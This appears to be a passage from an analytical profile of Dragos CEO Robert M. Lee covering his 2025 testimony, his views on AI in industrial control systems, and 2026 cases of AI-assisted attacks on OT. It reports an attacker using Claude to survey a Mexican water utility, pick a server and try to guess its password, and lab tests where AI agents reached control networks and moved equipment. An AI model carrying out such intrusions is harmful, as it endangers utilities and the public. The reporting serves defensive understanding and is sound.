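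Lee said he saw no conflict of interest, since he is kept away from purchasing decisions and the ethics rules make it harder for him to promote Dragos to the government. Those rules deal with contracts and do less about the broader problem that a national plan built around OT visibility would raise demand for his products, even if he never mentioned them.

Lee was planning how soldiers might help a utility during a war or a large coordinated attack, which no single company could handle, and he wants private responders to take part. The plan therefore differs from the government takeover of incident response that he argued against in 2020, though it may also look like a reversal.

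### The July 2025 hearing

Lee testified before a subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security on 22 July 2025, at a hearing to mark the 15th anniversary of Stuxnet's discovery. Zetter, Gleason and Tatyana Bolton, who leads a coalition of OT security companies, also testified. "We are not prepared for a major attack on our critical infrastructure," Lee said, adding that most operators would still fail to detect Stuxnet. Dragos was tracking more than 25 groups that targeted OT, up from 14 state groups in 2020, and knew of nine families of malware made for industrial systems.

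His example of a good defence came from the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The FBI warned the utility that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, was probably targeting it. The utility used a federally funded grant to install Dragos's software, found the intruders and changed its network to keep them out. The case is a success story about Lee's own product, and it fits the division of labour he has recommended since 2020, in which the government supplies intelligence and money and private companies supply the tools.

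Several of his recommendations followed from that division. He asked Congress to pay for utilities to install existing technology instead of paying agencies to invent their own. He also asked that the government describe the threat and the desired result but let operators choose the method. Zetter objected that small utilities had relied on CISA because they could not afford private help. Grants would address her objection only if they lasted, and members worried that the main programme for state and local governments was about to expire.

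Lee also wanted minimum standards for suppliers, including Dragos, and perhaps limits on who could sell to critical infrastructure at all. He said he was surprised at how freely he could make "willfully poor security choices" to raise his profits and still sell to power companies. Such requirements might improve security, but an established company could meet them more easily than a new one.

An exchange at the hearing illustrated the problem of conflicting advice. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked for one piece of paper he could hand to people in his district, and Lee referred him to the Five Critical Controls. Bolton then mentioned that CISA also had a list of five. When Luttrell asked whether the lists were the same, she said they were not. Lee had seen similar confusion in 2021, when he led the OT side of the response to the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel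 supplier to the East Coast. He said the FBI and CISA had fought over territory during the response, and that operators "view them as children".

Some of his numbers were rough. He said that about 95% of security spending went to IT and 5% to OT, but called the figures anecdotal. He also said that about 98% of the country was below a "cyber poverty line". When a member asked about this, he said he meant the 95 to 98% of electric and water utilities with revenue under about $100 million. Revenue measures a utility's size, and a small utility can be well defended, as Littleton was.

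Lee made a more serious claim when Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, asked about American offensive power. He said he knew of "numerous cases", including explosions, that the government was treating as maintenance problems but that "were actually cyber attacks". He named none, possibly because of secrecy. His claim deserves the same caution he showed a decade earlier, when he rejected the story of the Turkish pipeline because nobody had produced evidence for it. He is right that root cause analysis matters, because a country that cannot tell an attack from an accident does not know when to retaliate.

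Lee thought the United States showed its offensive strength too rarely. He did not want attacks on civilian infrastructure, and he warned that retaliation could escalate if parts of the enemy's government did not know their own side had struck first. As an Air Force officer and for years afterwards, he had opposed a separate military service for cyber operations, but he said he now supported creating one, provided that it trained and equipped people and left operations to the existing commands.

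Neither Lee's opening statement nor his written testimony mentions AI, but other speakers brought it up. Gleason described using it to detect unfamiliar methods of attack. When Gimenez asked whether malware could evolve to protect itself, Zetter said she had seen early signs and that AI could make malware more autonomous and quicker to adapt. She also suggested that Lee would know more, but Gimenez moved on without asking him.

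## What Lee says about AI in industrial systems

In January 2026 Lee said that hackers with AI worried him less than what companies were doing to their own plants. "I think there's a lot of hype there," he said of AI cyber threats in an interview for Cyber Daily's *OT overload* (2026). He thought the larger danger came from adding AI, automation and new connections to plants whose owners no longer understood all the ways they ran. He presented this as the latest of four phases in OT security:

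| Period | What changed | Result, in Lee's view |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2021 | Attackers had to design each disruptive attack for one kind of site, and states feared retaliation | Attacks were rare but serious |
| From 2021 | PIPEDREAM could work across industries, and attacks in Ukraine and elsewhere brought no real retaliation | Attacks could become more frequent |
| From 2024 | States shared infrastructure and knowledge with activist hackers and ransomware groups | Many more groups could disrupt plants |
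| Beginning in 2026 | Companies install AI and complex automation | Plants become harder to understand and defend |

The changes now come about three years apart or less, but by Lee's account a typical company spends one planning cycle getting a budget approved and then starts a two-year project. His dates are rough. Nobody had used PIPEDREAM on its targets, so 2021 marks a new capability rather than a rise in attacks. The evidence for 2024 comes from Dragos itself.

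### ZionSiphon and the Monterrey intrusion

Two Dragos case studies from 2026 are relevant to the question of hype, though Lee wrote neither. One is about ZionSiphon, malware meant to sabotage chlorine and pressure controls at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a copy first appeared on 29 June 2025, days after the war between Israel and Iran ended. The security company Darktrace published an analysis in April 2026, and the press presented the malware as a new kind of danger.

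Jimmy Wylie, who had led Dragos's analysis of TRISIS and PIPEDREAM, replied in the company's *ZionSiphon* that the code was broken and could not do serious harm. He judged that its makers had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and knew almost nothing about desalination. The malware looked for programs and folders that he called fictional, probably generated by the model. Making it work would take months of research and probably a break-in at the target plant.

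Darktrace agreed that its sample did not work, because of an error in the code's country check. But it thought the sample might be a "developmental build", as Sivesind (2026) reported in *ZionSiphon*, and saw signs of growing experimentation with such malware. DomainTools' *ZionSiphon OT Malware First Attempts?* took a position in between, finding the same kind of error but calling the design "coherent and deliberate". It cited the names of real Israeli plants and the folders the malware looked for.

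If Wylie is right that the folders are fictional, they show only that the makers had the vocabulary of water treatment, which a language model can supply, without necessarily understanding how a plant works. Wylie withheld the technical details to avoid helping anyone repair the malware, so outsiders can't fully check his verdict. His case against this sample is still the stronger one, because he identified faults that would remain even if someone fixed the country check. But it doesn't resolve Darktrace's concern about the trend, since a failed attempt from mid-2025 is a poor guide to what later models can write.

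In *Dragos*, CyberScoop described the episode as part of a continuing dispute over how much attention defenders should give AI-enabled hacking. Wylie wanted water utilities to spend their limited time on groups with a record of real intrusions, such as VOLTZITE, Dragos's name for a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon.

The other case was a real intrusion. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, by an analyst the company identifies only as Jay, describes what happened there in January. The attacker, already inside the office network, used Claude to survey it. Claude picked out a server that passed data between the office and the industrial equipment, judged it a valuable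 target and tried to guess its password. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the OT network.

Researchers at Gambit Security had recovered the attacker's materials, and Dragos examined more than 350 items, mostly AI-written scripts. These can show what the tools did and how the attacker improved them, but not how long the same person would have needed without AI, so Jay's conclusion that AI cut days or weeks of work to hours is an estimate. The materials also can't show how many other attackers work this way. Investigators would also need recordings from the OT network itself to rule out an intrusion into the plant.

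Jay wrote that the methods were familiar and that Dragos had not seen AI cause industrial disruption on its own. That fits Lee's remark about hype. But the attacker had shown no knowledge of industrial systems or earlier interest in them, and Claude supplied both the knowledge and the target. In Lee's account of the years before 2021, attacks were rare partly because they required specialist knowledge. The Monterrey case suggests that AI is removing some of that protection.

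### AI inside the control loop

In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, a World Economic Forum article published on 11 September, Lee (2026) set out his main concern, that companies are moving AI from supporting work into the control loop. At the water tank, AI in a supporting role might forecast demand and leave the operator to choose the level. Inside the loop, it would change the target itself, perhaps filling the tank at night when electricity is cheap. Lee wrote that early adopters were already installing AI controllers, and that some companies were exploring AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, at mines and at wind, solar and battery farms. He wrote that pressure from boards and investors was leaving less time for testing and reducing scrutiny of new suppliers. He did not say how many plants had put AI in the control loop.

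Lee described two ways this could go wrong. In one, the AI market falls and a supplier's product disappears overnight. If that product sets the tank's target level, the operators need a safe setting to return to and must still know how to run the pump without the product. He told companies to ask suppliers what continuity they guarantee.

In the other, something fails and nobody can work out why. If the tank overflows, the cause might be an intruder, a stuck sensor, an operator's mistake or, now, a decision by the AI. In his slides for the annual *Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report*, Lee (2026) argued that a company cannot identify the cause unless it was recording the network beforehand. According to the slides, 30% of Dragos's incident response cases began with someone noticing only that "something is wrong", and 56% of organisations had no OT visibility. According to Dragos' *Launched*,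 the report draws on the company's own monitoring, incident and consulting work, so these percentages may not hold for industry as a whole.

Lee proposed that companies test AI, and keep assessing it, as rigorously as they have tested control systems. He also proposed that they install OT monitoring before adopting more AI, record which operations depend on AI, and keep the ability to run without it. His work in Ukraine supports the last proposal, since distributors there restored power by hand.

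Monitoring would solve only part of the root cause problem. A recording of the tank's network might show that the AI raised the target to five metres at two in the morning, but not why. To find out why, engineers would also need to know which version of the AI was running and what data it had received. Lee does not include keeping such records among his remedies.

He also argued that companies are adding AI just as attackers are learning how control loops work. His slides give direct evidence for two groups, VOLTZITE and AZURITE, which stole configuration files or alarm data from industrial networks. The evidence for a third, KAMACITE, is weaker. From March to July 2025 it scanned American operator screens, motor drives, power meters and remote connections. Together these devices can make up a control loop, so Lee inferred that the group was mapping whole loops. He calls the scanning reconnaissance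 in his slides, consistent with what he told Norse about scans in 2015, but its purpose is still an assessment.

Lee's most serious example is the December 2025 attack on Poland's power system, which hit combined heat and power plants and the systems that manage wind and solar farms. He chose it because companies want AI to optimise this kind of equipment, but he did not say that the attackers used AI or that the Polish sites ran it. The attackers disabled communications at several sites and gained access to operational controls, but no customers lost power. In his February slides, Lee attributed the attack to ELECTRUM "with moderate confidence". In September he wrote that ELECTRUM had struck Poland, omitting the confidence level that his own rules require.

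### Five days against 42

Lee supported his case for monitoring with a comparison from the annual report. Industrial companies with comprehensive OT visibility took an average of five days to detect and contain ransomware, which locks a computer until the victim pays, compared with an average of 42 days across industry. In a Dragos press release, Lee said this was "proving that detection maturity directly correlates with response success".

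A correlation does not show that monitoring shortens incidents. A company with comprehensive monitoring probably also has more security staff, a practised response plan and a divided network that keeps ransomware from spreading. The response plan and the divided network are both on Lee's list of Five Critical Controls, so by his own reasoning they should shorten an incident too.

It is also unclear what the five days measure. Lee's slides give five days as the average "dwell time" for ransomware, without limiting the figure to companies with good visibility. Dwell time usually means how long intruders stay in a network before someone discovers them, which excludes the time needed to contain them.

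The 42-day average looks high beside a 2025 survey in which the SANS Institute found that organisations contained 55% of incidents within 48 hours. The survey covered all incidents, not only ransomware, and the two results may be compatible. If nine incidents took two days each to contain and another took 402 days, the average would be 42 days. A median would show whether a few very slow cases explain the gap.

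Dragos could test the claim better by comparing small utilities that use its free software with similar ones that don't. The utilities that signed up early might still be more careful, but the comparison would remove differences in size and budget. Monitoring very likely helps, because people cannot respond to an intrusion they have not noticed, but the published figures don't show how many of the 37 days it saves.

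### After January

Lee gave more weight to attackers' use of AI as the year went on. In June he wrote in Dragos' *What If Every Cybersecurity Analyst Had Ten Years of OT Experience?* that attackers were using AI to speed up reconnaissance and choose targets better. The abstract for his 10 September webinar, Dragos' *Frontier AI in OT Defense* (2026), says "We're now in the AI era" and calls AI the fastest shift yet in threats to OT. It describes this era as one in which adversaries attack with AI, whereas in January the AI phase had meant companies installing it.

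The abstract is promotional and may not be in Lee's words. According to the abstract, he would also separate real changes from hype and explain what the Monterrey case does not prove. He would draw on non-public work with laboratories that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the time, but outsiders cannot assess that work. His World Economic Forum article appeared the next day and was again mainly about adoption. In November he said in a Dragos press release that the effect of AI on customers' operations "hasn't been fully explored". He seems to have accepted a threat he played down in January while keeping his main concern.

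By then Lee had good reason to take the threat seriously. In early August dozens of American water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian hackers. Greig (2026) reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that on 19 August the NSA, the FBI and other agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers. The agencies called this "an active threat" and said AI had dramatically reduced the time and expertise that such tools require. They thought the attackers were probably still exploring and preparing.

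The damage was limited. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reported that hackers affected water pressure in some towns and that officials advised people to boil their water as a precaution. Experts told her that AI was helping attackers exploit old weaknesses faster, much as Jay had concluded about Monterrey. The reports do not show how many of the water intrusions would have happened without AI.

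Laboratory tests that autumn suggested that AI could do more than these incidents showed. In October the consulting firm Booz Allen reported on eight scenarios in an isolated industrial laboratory. AI models met every objective, adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). In one run they went from a foothold at the network's edge to the control network in just over 16 minutes. At Monterrey, by contrast, a password had been enough to stop Claude. However, a laboratory may have weaker defences than a real plant and no operators trying to remove the intruder.

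The security company Frenos tested whether AI models could plan attacks, not carry them out. It gave 10 unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked for complete attack plans, 2,520 times in all. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2% and the best American one in 5.2%. Frenos used a simple set-up and thought a better one would raise the scores.

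A third test, by the security company Forescout, bears on Lee's 2019 argument that differences between sites protect industry. Its researchers had Claude adapt a known attack from one model of controller to another made by the same company. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* that Claude succeeded, but the work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and ended by disabling the controller. That is slow for software but cheaper than a team of specialists. If AI makes such conversions routine, a town gains less protection from using a different pump controller from its neighbour's. Even if an attacker failed to take control of the pump and only disabled the controller, the town would still be without a working controller.

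Lee was right in January that talk of AI attacks was out of proportion to the damage they had done. His ranking of the two dangers looks weaker by the end of the year. Officials have documented attackers using AI against industrial controllers, while Lee has named no plant where AI in the control loop caused an accident or where a supplier's collapse stopped work. His warning is still reasonable, because companies have to prepare for such failures before they happen, and the first ones might go unnoticed if records are poor.

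### Dragos's own use of AI

Dragos launched an AI assistant, EmberAI, in June 2026. Analysts can ask it in ordinary language about the devices, vulnerabilities and activity on their networks, and it answers using Dragos's threat intelligence. SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026) reported that analysts still make the final decision. Lee wrote in Dragos's announcement that AI would not replace analysts and that human judgment would remain essential "for the foreseeable future".

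EmberAI advises people and does not run equipment, so selling it is consistent with Lee's warning about the control loop. His claim that IT analysts can now "operate as if they have a decade of OT" is much harder to accept, because he offered no test of it and an analyst without that experience is the least likely to notice when the assistant is wrong.

Dragos has published more evidence about its use of AI to find flaws in its own software. It joined Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. In *Dragos Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing to Strengthen Security Across Critical Infrastructure*, Lavender wrote that Dragos also wanted to learn how such models perform on the kinds of software that run OT environments.

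Garrett Bladow, the engineer who joined Lee for the September webinar, described the results in Dragos' *Refuted by Default*. The model reported hundreds of flaws, but most of the reports were wrong. Dragos therefore had one group of AI agents propose flaws and another try to disprove them. The second group saw only the claim, so a persuasive explanation could not sway it. Other agents then had to demonstrate the surviving flaws on a test system, and a final agent criticised the argument for each.

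The largest run took three days and produced 2,094 possible flaws. The sceptical agents rejected about 79% of them. Dragos then tested ten ways of combining surviving flaws into a longer attack. Five worked completely, four worked partly and one failed. The agents had rated eight of the ten as critical, but only two kept that rating after testing. In separate work on running products, Dragos proved 86 flaws with working demonstrations. Bladow wrote that the company had fixed all the vulnerabilities it identified.

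These are Dragos's own figures about its products, but a security company has little reason to exaggerate the number of vulnerabilities in its software. They support the view that a frontier model makes many false claims but still finds serious flaws. They also show a risk in following Lee's advice. Monitoring software sits inside the plant's network, and Bladow acknowledged that a defect in it gives an attacker a way in.

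Rob T. Lee's appointment as Chief AI Officer in November extended this work to customers' plants. He reports to Robert M. Lee and advises companies on adopting and securing AI. In the announcement, he said that plants must decide what a model may touch, where it must show its work and when a person must be involved. Requiring a model to show its work could produce a record of why the AI acted, which comes closer to solving the problem of the overflowing tank than Robert M. Lee's article does.

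Dragos gains from Robert M. Lee's advice whether the larger danger is attackers using AI well or plants' own AI failing, because plants need monitoring to detect the attacks and explain the failures. Dragos makes the same case for visibility in a sales paper, then explains how its product provides it. The Bloomberg dispute had raised a similar question about Lee's advice to the White House. His interest doesn't make the advice wrong, but it is a good reason to seek independent evidence for figures such as the five days and the 42.

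Lee's public comments on AI are about industrial systems, the people who attack them and the analysts who defend them. He takes no position in these comments on wider risks, such as whether advanced AI could escape human control.
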